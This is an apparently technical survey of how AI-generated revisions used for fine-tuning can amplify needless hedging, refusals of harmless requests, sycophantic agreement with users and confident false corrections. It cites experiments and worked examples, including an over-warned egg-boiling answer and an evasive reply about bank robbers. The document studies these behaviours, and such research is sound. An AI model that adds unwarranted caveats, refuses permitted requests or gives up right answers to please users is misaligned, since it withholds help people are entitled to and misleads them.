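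Small errors in the fit barely affect this argument. Suppose the student's probability for any set of possible answers is within 5 percentage points of that set's share of the revisions. Hedged answers are one such set, so if 60 per cent of the revisions are hedged, the student must hedge between 55 and 65 per cent of the time.

A student that confuses different kinds of prompt does not necessarily increase the overall rate of a bias. Suppose a fifth of the prompts are medical, and 60 per cent of the medical revisions hedge but no others do, so that 12 per cent of all revisions hedge. A student that cannot tell medical prompts from the rest has the lowest loss if it hedges 12 per cent of the time on every kind of prompt. It now hedges on other topics, such as cooking, but it hedges less on medicine, so the overall rate stays the same. If the training set had contained only the medical prompts,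 the same student might have hedged on 60 per cent of cooking questions too.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested how well a small model could copy known proportions after fine-tuning on survey questions and the share of people who chose each option. On new survey questions, fine-tuning reduced the average distance between the model's probabilities and people's answers from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. Choosing the best single temperature for the original model reduced it only to 0.17. The distance does not show whether the remaining errors exaggerated the most popular answers.

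Copying was much less accurate for open-ended answers to quiz-show questions, which are closer to revisions. The distance from people's answers, where 1 means no overlap, fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. Jo trained a one-billion-parameter model on a tenth of the quiz questions, so a larger student with more data might do better.

An inaccurate student can also show a bias less often than its data does. In Taori and Hashimoto's GPT-2 experiment, a classifier labelled 23 per cent of the original text as toxic but only 14.5 per cent of the first model's sampled completions.

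The argument also depends on how a model generates text. Diffusion language models fill in a row of blanks over several steps, in an order that can depend on which words seem most certain. Che and colleagues found that stories generated with the default method of one such model, LLaDA, exaggerated the model's own gender probabilities at every temperature tested, including 1. Such a model may therefore not reproduce the proportions in its training data, even if it fits the data perfectly and is sampled at temperature 1.

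### When to expect amplification

A student is most likely to amplify a bias when it answers at a low temperature and the bias appears in most revisions for some kind of prompt, especially if the bias is expressed in stock wording. Amplification is also likely when the student meets prompts that the revisions did not cover, or when a model repeatedly revises, selects and learns from its own text without outside correction. Training that rewards preferred answers can also strengthen a bias, as Sharma and colleagues found for sycophancy, because it does not aim to match the bias's rate in the data. A well-fitted student that writes from left to right at temperature 1, on prompts like those in its training set, is more likely to reproduce the bias at its rate in the data than to amplify it.

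A student may also have a higher hedging rate than the revisions it is trained on because its rate was already higher before training. For example, a short training run on revisions with a hedging rate of 60 per cent might lower the student's rate from 80 to 70 per cent. Training has then reduced the bias, although the student's rate is still above that of the data.

For the developer with 10,000 rewrites, whether the student exaggerates the bias depends on how the 1,500 needless warnings are distributed. Suppose the student learns the rates exactly and makes a single choice about whether to add the warning. If the warnings are spread randomly across prompts, the student adds one to 15 per cent of answers at temperature 1, about 3 per cent at temperature 0.5 and none under greedy decoding. If they are all in the revisions for 2,000 medical prompts, 75 per cent of those revisions have one.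 The student then adds the warning to 90 per cent of medical answers at temperature 0.5 and to all of them under greedy decoding. On the same mix of prompts, greedy decoding would produce 2,000 warnings, compared with 1,500 in the training data.

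## Added hedging and evasive answers

Hedging means qualifications, disclaimers or evasions that the evidence does not warrant, such as the needless warning in the developer's rewrites. But answers should reflect the model's uncertainty, so a revision that adds a missing qualification is an improvement.

### Hedging and warranted uncertainty

A qualification is right when it is calibrated, meaning that the confidence it conveys matches how often answers with that qualification are correct. If readers take "probably" to mean about 60 per cent, about 60 per cent of answers containing "probably" should be correct.

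Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and gets right 98 of the easy ones and 60 of the hard ones. If it states the easy answers plainly and adds "probably" to the hard ones, its wording is close to calibrated. A reader who checks only the answers with "probably" will find 40 of the 42 mistakes.

If a reviser adds "probably" to the easy answers too, the word understates their reliability by 38 percentage points. It also no longer helps the reader decide which answers to check, and a random half of the 200 would contain only 21 of the mistakes on average.

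Models can hedge too much and too little at the same time. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models expressed no doubt in 75.3 per cent of their wrong answers, but expressed doubt in 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent for answers that didn't. The wording was therefore only a weak guide to which answers were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader relying on the wording alone would identify the wrong one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

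Rewriting can also improve calibration. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that estimates a model's confidence in each answer, adds a phrase expressing that confidence, and fine-tunes the model on the results. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model rewrite answers using phrases from a list that records how much confidence each one conveys. Both methods add many qualifications, but these vary with confidence. Matching a model's own confidence does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can be confidently wrong.

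### Why revision adds caveats

Ordinary revision instructions ask for faults without including an estimate of confidence, and many assume that faults exist. Of the 16 critique instructions that Bai and colleagues used, five ask how the answer was harmful or objectionable, and four ask for the strongest argument that it was harmful or could be better. Most of the rest ask whether there was a problem, but the instruction to rewrite comes next regardless of the model's reply. The template in *Beyond Preferences* tells the model to identify issues and then list the required changes. The model could return an empty list, but the template doesn't suggest this.

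When a critique identifies a fault, the model has to change something, and adding a caveat is probably the easiest change. Correcting a claim requires better information, and removing material may make the answer less useful. A caveat addresses the criticism in a few words and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. It is also rarely false, since almost any advice could go wrong for somebody.

Also, none of the 16 pairs of critique and revision instructions penalises excess caution, although three of the 16 principles for the later reinforcement learning stage do. One of those three discourages answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". A later revision pass aimed only at harm is unlikely to remove a caveat, so caveats can accumulate over four passes, as in the earlier calculation.

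Models don't always add hedging or evasion when they revise. In the example about stealing from a grocery store, the model's second critique called the answer "perfect", and the revision barely changed it. Small changes to the instructions may help. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports that models stopped needlessly changing harmless answers when the instructions listed the kinds of harm and added "if necessary" to the condition for refusing, though it gives no counts.

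An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the model answers, "Ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." When the program asks how this might be harmful, the model replies that the answer lacks a warning about burns, ignores food poisoning, and gives one time as if it suited every egg. It then writes this revision:

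> Cooking times can vary, so it is difficult to give an exact figure, but around ten minutes may be suitable for many eggs. Please be careful with boiling water, as it can cause serious burns. Undercooked eggs may carry a risk of illness, so consider consulting a health professional if you have any concerns.

The revision gives the same cooking time, which is just as likely to be right as before. A cook might accept one qualification, that large eggs need a little longer, but the revision has about six, and none would help someone cooking a large egg. It also omits the original's advice about cooling.

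### Revising for a critic

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether requests for criticism cause models to add hedging. They gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and counted ungrounded qualifications, which limit or question a claim without support in the material the model had.

When asked only to polish the paragraph, none of the models added hedging. When asked to make it scientifically accurate, or able to hold up under peer review, recent GPT models added a lot. Asking the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 then added hedging. Asking them to maximise the chance of acceptance had much less effect, so the prospect of criticism seems to matter more than the stakes.

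Another of their experiments is closer to a revision pipeline. Each model wrote a peer review that listed the paragraph's weaknesses, revised the paragraph to address them, and repeated this twice. The table gives the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, polishing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 1.10 | not tested |
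| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.42 | 1.62 | 1.44 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.87 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The rates for the GPT models did not rise steadily, but the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length, so the number of qualifications per paragraph rose for all four models. The instructions did not allow new results or analyses, so the models had few ways to address a criticism other than weakening a claim. The effect may be smaller when a reviser can fix the problem being criticized.

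Some of the added caution was justified. Two PhD students took 60 of the qualifications from rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns and checked them against the full papers. Both judged 36 of them redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. GPT-6-astra also withdrew some of the original claims. Of the 18 changes that both students classed as retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary.

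A model used to filter revisions may favour the redundant caveats. Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the qualifying parts of these rewrites, and two AI reviewers then scored the rewrites an average of 0.82 points lower out of 10. Lost content may explain part of this drop. Four human readers, however, rated GPT-6-astra's cautious versions harder to read than its polished ones, with ease-of-reading scores of 5.05 and 5.75 out of 7.

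Training can also give a scoring model a preference for hedged answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model, which scores answers for use in training, on pairs in which the better answer was longer and more hedged. The correlation between the model's preferences and the amount of hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

### Evasive answers in Constitutional AI

Liao and colleagues did not fine-tune a student, so their results concern only the reviser. Constitutional AI did fine-tune a model on revisions, and one of its aims was to eliminate evasive answers. Bai and colleagues' earlier assistant, trained on human ratings, often answered sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that". After one objectionable question, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful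 requests, so the pattern came from human labels rather than a model's revisions.

Bai and colleagues read samples and judged that the revisions were rarely evasive and that the final model was "virtually never evasive". This is evidence that revision need not lead to refusals. But they did not count needless warnings, which a model can add even when it engages with a question. The answers to ordinary requests in the training data would also have made the model less likely to add warnings to everything.

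"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that too much reinforcement learning led the model to answer most harmful prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", and sometimes to be overly harsh. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. This result does not show that supervised fine-tuning on revisions has the same effect.

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the method with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of its own final revisions. For the second stage, Zhang used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair.

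The share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HEx-PHI test set fell from 71 to 42 per cent, a relative reduction of 40.8 per cent. Helpfulness, measured as the average score on the two-turn conversations of MT-Bench, fell by 9.8 per cent, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of this loss was in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a fall from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first.

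The final model also ended some answers by repeating polite closing sentences. Zhang's explanation is that many of the revisions repeated emojis, and the small model learned to do the same with whole sentences. This would be a clear case of a model learning an error shared by many revisions, but Zhang did not test it by training a second model on cleaned revisions. The scores compare the final model with the model before either stage, so they do not isolate the effect of the revisions. They also do not measure hedging, since repetition alone could have lowered the helpfulness score.

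One of Zhang's examples does show evasion. A user asks which bank robbers have been the most effective over the years, and the model begins a list with John Dillinger. In its critique, the model writes that nothing in the answer is offensive but that the question hints at admiration for crime. The revision opens by stating that criminal activity is serious. After fine-tuning on the revisions, the model answered the same question twice. In the answer GPT-4o preferred, the model declined, saying the question would take "an immense amount of research". The other answer opened with a reminder that bank robbery is a serious crime.

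### Needless refusals after fine-tuning

Researchers have measured an extreme form of evasion, the refusal of harmless requests, more carefully than they have measured hedging. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 responses to harmful requests. A larger model had edited the 256 responses into several versions. The researchers then tested the models on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about where to "shoot a good photo". The results for Llama-3.1-8B on one such test, XSTest, were:

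| Responses to harmful requests in the training data | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| A standard refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% |
| One of 15 different refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% |
| Reasons only | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% |

All five versions of the model complied with at most 6 per cent of openly harmful requests. The standard sentence therefore did little to improve safety, but it made the model refuse many more harmless requests. A friendly opening had a similar effect, so the fixed wording seems to matter as well as its meaning. Kim and Kim used greedy decoding, which favours stock openings over varied ones.

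The researchers also linked the refusals to single words. In one version, they added the standard sentence only to the 51 or so training responses whose requests contained "shoot". The model then answered 72 per cent of harmless questions with that word, down from 88 per cent. Its answer rates for questions with "drug", "kill" or "steal" hardly changed. The rate for "money" also fell, but it fell whichever word the researchers chose.

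The refusals in this training data were correct because the requests were harmful. The fault appeared only when the student extended them to other prompts. A developer can therefore find the caution in every revision justified and still train a student that hedges needlessly.

A student model can learn caution even when cautious answers are a small share of its training set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5 per cent of the data, yet the model responded safely to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts.

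Harmless examples can limit the spread, especially if they resemble the risky ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), training with 248 harmless requests that shared features with harmful ones led to far fewer needless refusals than training with about 22,000 generic requests. Adding similar borderline examples in *STAR-1* (2025) raised the share of harmless requests that models answered properly from 68.9 to 78.1 per cent, but lowered their safety score from 94.0 to 90.3 per cent. The ordinary requests in Constitutional AI may therefore have done little to prevent hedging on questions that only sound dangerous.

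### When caution is the aim

If the principles require caution, the developer wanted some of the added caveats. Bai and colleagues suggest that their method could train an assistant that "heavily caveats certain categories of advice". The trusted answer for such an assistant contains the caveats, so a revision that omits them is wrong.

The standard for judging evasive answers can also change. Bai and colleagues originally had crowdworkers choose the more harmless of two answers, but later instructed them to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. A canned refusal that won under the original rule could therefore lose under the later one.

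Developers' current guidance allows caution within limits. OpenAI reorganised its public guidelines for model behaviour in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In the new version, honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). By that standard, feigning doubt about a well-known fact is a fault. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), recommended expressing uncertainty to limit mistakes, but it also let users override many default instructions to avoid paternalism. Guidance like this affects a revision set only if the critique and revision instructions reflect it.

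A system can refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) describes an overseer model that screens requests against a written constitution. After the researchers reworded the constitution, the overseer and Claude Sonnet 4 together refused 2.27 per cent of harmless requests, the same as Claude alone. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 72.0 to 96.6 per cent. The overseer ran while the system was in use, so the result does not show what fine-tuning would do.

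The same researchers found that a count of needless refusals can be too high. They read 19 refusals that an intermediate version gave to supposedly harmless requests, and judged 11 appropriate, 3 debatable and 5 mistaken.

A developer can separate intended caution from hedging by listing the caveats the principles require for each kind of prompt before anyone counts errors. If the principles require one warning on questions about drug doses and the revisions average three, the average error is two extra warnings, even though the developer asked for caution.

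## Agreement with the user regardless of the facts

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or a fair judgment do not support it. A sycophantic reviser gives different answers to people with different beliefs, whereas one that hedges may add the same caveat for everyone. For example, a sycophantic reviser might tell one user that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon but agree with another who says it is.

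Researchers mostly measure three forms of sycophancy: giving up a right answer under pushback, echoing a stated opinion, and sparing the user's feelings in advice. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used one benchmark for each:

- SycEval poses mathematical and medical questions and then disputes the model's answers, with rebuttals that escalate from plain disagreement to an argument with a citation. The score is the rate at which right answers become wrong.
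- In a set of prompts by Perez and colleagues, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports on philosophy, politics or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views, so 50 per cent would be neutral.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice, partly with posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A judge model checks whether each answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

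A single score can mislead even within one of these forms. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with 11 frontier models. Some models gave in mainly to users who asserted the opposite verdict, and others to users who only questioned the answer. A model's rank for giving in to one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to its rank for the other.

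Sycophancy also varies by topic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic figures in which a classifier found it in 9 per cent of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. In a revision set, such differences would be part of u(x), and an average over all prompts would hide them.

### When giving way is right

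When a model changes its answer under pressure, it can correct a mistake or introduce one. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both effects in four small open models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then received the reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model gives up, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is

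(1 − a)c − ak

The challenge therefore helps when a is below c/(c + k).

Qwen3-4B answered 66 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly at first. When it had up to 1,024 tokens to respond to the challenge, it gave up 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. With only 96 tokens, it gave up 8.4 per cent and corrected 12.3 per cent, and its accuracy fell slightly. A pipeline that asks for a written critique before the revision also gives the reviser some extra tokens for reasoning.

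At the rates for long replies, challenging every answer breaks even when 76 per cent of the first answers are right. If 90 per cent were right and the same rates held, it would lower accuracy by about 8 points. But the rates depend on the questions. On a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B started at 85.9 per cent, changed only 3.6 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, and gained 3.9 points. Reviewers of a revision set should therefore count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

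### Two routes into revisions

An opinion in the user's prompt can lead the reviser to agree with it even when it is wrong. Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics will clear up my cold, so how many days should I take them?" The first answer explains that antibiotics do not work on colds. When prompted for ways to improve the answer, the reviser criticizes it for dismissing the user's plan. The revision then says that antibiotics may help some people. None of the instructions asked for agreement, but the user's belief made changes that support it more likely than changes that contradict it.

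*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of deference by placing a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. When the suggestion was wrong, fine-tuned models adopted it on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. A sentence that only mentioned B as one of the options also made B a more likely answer.

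A reviser may also accept a critique regardless of its merits. When Yao and colleagues sent the same suggestion after the fine-tuned models had answered, the models adopted it on 61 to 100 per cent of those questions. Most of them gave up answers they were confident in nearly as readily as answers they were unsure of, so they were not weighing the suggestion against their own confidence. Revision follows the same order of answer, objection and new answer, although the reviser usually writes the objection itself.

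The order itself seems to matter. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a counterargument more often when a user raised it in a follow-up than when the models judged both answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made a counterargument more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual feedback swayed the models more than formal critiques did, so the formal language of most revision instructions may offer some protection.

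In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them another model's supposed answer and stated accuracy. From that accuracy, the researchers calculated how much the advice should have changed an ideal observer's confidence. Unlike the ideal observer, the models gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them.

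The researchers also found the opposite tendency, in which a model keeps its own first answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when they hid its first answer, but in only 13.1 per cent when they showed it. A reviser normally has its first answer in its input, which may make it less likely to change that answer.

Models do not always follow a critique. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a small pilot in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems and reviewed its own solutions. It wrongly rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. When it revised those 18, it kept 15 of them by disregarding its own mistaken reviews, and changed the other 3 to wrong answers.

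*ReCrit* (2026), a method for training models to respond to criticism, defines sycophancy as any change from a right solution to a wrong one after a critic's feedback. That definition is easy to apply, but it does not distinguish deferring to criticism from being mistakenly persuaded by a plausible argument.

### A cue that the student can read

A reviser can introduce errors by agreeing with a user's opinion or by giving way to a mistaken critique, and the student can learn different things from each. The user's opinion is part of the prompt, so the student can use it to predict the revision, much as the student in Burns and colleagues' experiment used a line that revealed the weak model's label. The critique is usually missing from the training data, so the student can learn the resulting wrong answer but can't learn to give way to criticism unless the prompts include conversations in which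 users push back.

Agreement is also easy to learn because users are often right. Suppose 1,000 prompts contain a user's proposed answer, which is right in 700 cases and wrong in 300. Even if every revision is correct, 70 per cent of them agree with the user. A student that cannot distinguish right proposals from wrong ones minimises its loss by agreeing 70 per cent of the time, and under greedy decoding it always agrees. If the reviser also endorses 200 of the wrong proposals, 90 per cent of the revisions agree with the user.

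Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Gemma 2B on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's solution was always correct. Each training answer praised the solution and then worked through the problem. Although none of these answers endorsed a mistake, the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too, including on other kinds of task.

Telling the model in each training prompt that the user was correct reduced the effect, probably because training then put less pressure on the model to learn agreement as a general habit. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

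Other training data can weaken the cue. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes how fine-tuning on artificial examples stopped models from following a user's incorrect opinion. The method worked best after the researchers removed claims that the model could not classify as true or false. This fits the example of the 1,000 prompts, because a student that cannot classify a claim has little basis for its answer except the user's opinion.

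*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user states a preference for a wrong answer. One version trains the model to give its response to the plain question in both cases. A revision pipeline could similarly remove the user's opinion from the prompt before revising the response, then restore it for training. The user's opinion would then not affect the answer, but the answer might also fail to explain why that opinion is wrong.

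Changes to training data have reduced sycophancy in a commercial model as well. After Anthropic added new data on personal guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved in other areas too.

### The dispute over where sycophancy comes from

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that people or other models prefer. If that were the only source, supervised fine-tuning on revisions would carry little risk of sycophancy unless a preference-trained reviser had introduced it into the revisions.

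Yang and colleagues tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (pushback) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
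| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez (opinions) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (advice) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the supervised model scored at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a further stage of reinforcement learning.

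The 92 per cent figure means that preference training added little sycophancy, not that supervised fine-tuning created it. The evidence that supervised fine-tuning contributed is strongest for advice, where scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base and supervised models. For pushback, the base models scored highest.

Those high base scores are hard to interpret because base models often produced malformed text, which the researchers had to filter out, and because a model that changes its answers for no reason will also do badly on a pushback test. Yao and colleagues found nearly the opposite with multiple-choice questions and a bare objection. Their base models mostly kept their answers, while every fine-tuned version gave them up more often. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised model gave up its answers most often, and preference training made this less frequent. However, all the base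 models deferred to a claim in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the supervised data was written by other companies' models, which had themselves been through preference training. Preference training could therefore have shaped the supervised stage indirectly. It could affect a revision set in the same way if the reviser is a finished commercial assistant.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, controlled for answers that change without pressure. They gave models short moral accounts, wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and compared the effect of an opposing opinion with that of a neutral remark. The control was necessary because, at the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B changed the verdict with an average probability of 0.46 after the neutral remark alone.

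Across 741 saved versions from 30 lines of models, sycophancy was usually present before post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Post-training raised or lowered the effect of an opposing opinion by a median of 11 percentage points. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect rose from 24 to 59 points soon after the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning and then rose from 10 to 27 points.

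Which questions a model yielded on depended mostly on its post-training. Two assistants built from the same Llama base model judged a story about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised one assistant's probability of changing its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, and the other's only from 0.49 to 0.60. A developer who wants to know where a reviser is sycophantic therefore has to test that reviser, because another model with the same base may yield on different prompts.

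### When preference training makes it worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference training should increase sycophancy in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied training in which a language model learns to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, without changing too much from the original model. The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers.

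Whether training makes a language model agree more often with users' false beliefs depends on how the reward model scores the answers the language model already gives to such users. Light training makes agreement more common if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct the user, and less common if they score lower. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

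In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of training, and then rescales the results. A model that never agreed with a false belief would therefore not start to. If a model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time, β is 1, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, training raises agreement to 54 per cent. If agreeing answers score one point less, agreement falls to 14 per cent.

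Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the people who compare answers. If these people tend to choose agreement over correction, the reward model learns to favour agreement too. But even when most comparisons favour agreement, this bias may not appear, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement.

In a test with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common as the number of candidates grew. On the other prompts, it made sycophancy less common. A developer who uses such a reward model to select revisions could therefore add sycophancy to the data before fine-tuning begins.

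This analysis is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results, since the condition can hold for only some datasets. It explains how preference training can strengthen an existing tendency to agree, but not how the model acquired that tendency.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking answers

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. They challenged each answer in 11 ways without naming an alternative. The share of answers that became wrong rose from 12 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 32 per cent after preference training. This rise of 20 points is much larger than the 3.3 points Yang and colleagues measured for the same model, but the earlier test used longer rebuttals and had a much higher starting rate.

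About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs match a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B with a rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. To test the effect of this gap, Blank and colleagues trained 15 student models on pairs from different teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates. The student trained on the original Qwen pairing had a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate was 0.6 per cent.

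The training examples themselves looked neutral on agreement with the user. Only 4 per cent had more than one turn, and none showed the model wrongly accepting a correction. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9 per cent of preferred answers and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was usually the rejected one.

The researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked most closely to sycophancy, but this had little effect on the behaviour. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30 per cent of the dataset, produced the full increase. This suggests that many examples each contribute a small part of the effect, although the detection method may have missed the most important ones.

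The choice of teachers may also explain why studies of preference training disagree. The original Tülu 3 pairs came from a varied pool of models. Two studies, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Blank and colleagues, found that sycophancy under pushback fell slightly after training on these pairs. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the answers with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

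These experiments used preference pairs, not supervised revisions. A pair trains the student towards one answer and away from another, so the student can learn the difference between two teachers, whereas a revision set trains it only towards the revisions. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on the preferred answers alone, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with the pairs.

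If that smaller effect carries over to revisions, a sycophantic reviser could pass on some of its sycophancy through answers about neutral topics. Deleting every revision that agrees with a mistaken user would then not be enough, and the developer would need to choose a less sycophantic reviser. The risk would be greater if the developer used each revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one, because training would then reinforce any increase in sycophancy from the original to the revision.

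## Confident corrections that are wrong

A false correction is a revision that replaces something right with something wrong. Suppose a user asks how many moons Mars has, and the model correctly answers two. The model then critiques its answer for overlooking a recently discovered third moon and changes the number to three. The user expressed no opinion that could have caused this error, and the revision is worded without any hint of doubt.

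### What revision spoils and repairs

The arithmetic is the same as for the answers that Lee challenged. If a is the share of first answers that are right, f the share of right answers that revision spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs, the accuracy after revision is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

Suppose 80 of 100 first answers are right, and the reviser spoils 10 per cent of the right answers and corrects 20 per cent of the wrong ones. It spoils 8 right answers and corrects 4 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent, even though it corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it spoils right ones.

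Revision breaks even when the gains equal the losses, so that (1 − a)r = af, or

r/f = a/(1 − a)

In the example the required ratio is 4, so a reviser that spoils 10 per cent of right answers must repair at least 40 per cent of wrong ones to avoid lowering accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the ratio rises steeply, from 3 when 75 per cent of first answers are right to 19 when 95 per cent are. At 95 per cent, a reviser that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

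Repeated revision can lower accuracy further. Liu and Meng (2026), in *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, treat it as a chain in which each answer moves between right and wrong. If every pass spoils the same share f of right answers and fixes the same share r of wrong ones, accuracy approaches r/(r + f), whatever its starting value. In the example that limit is 0.67, and four passes reduce accuracy from 0.8 to 0.70. Real rates probably change from pass to pass. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026), three commercial models repaired their own programs up to ten times. The first attempt produced 53 per cent of the total improvement, so later attempts added much less on average.

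Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to calculate f, the share of right answers that revision spoils, or r, the share of wrong answers it repairs. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich calculates that, because only nine answers were wrong at first, GPT-4 repaired between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. That puts f between 4 and 9 per cent, but r could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

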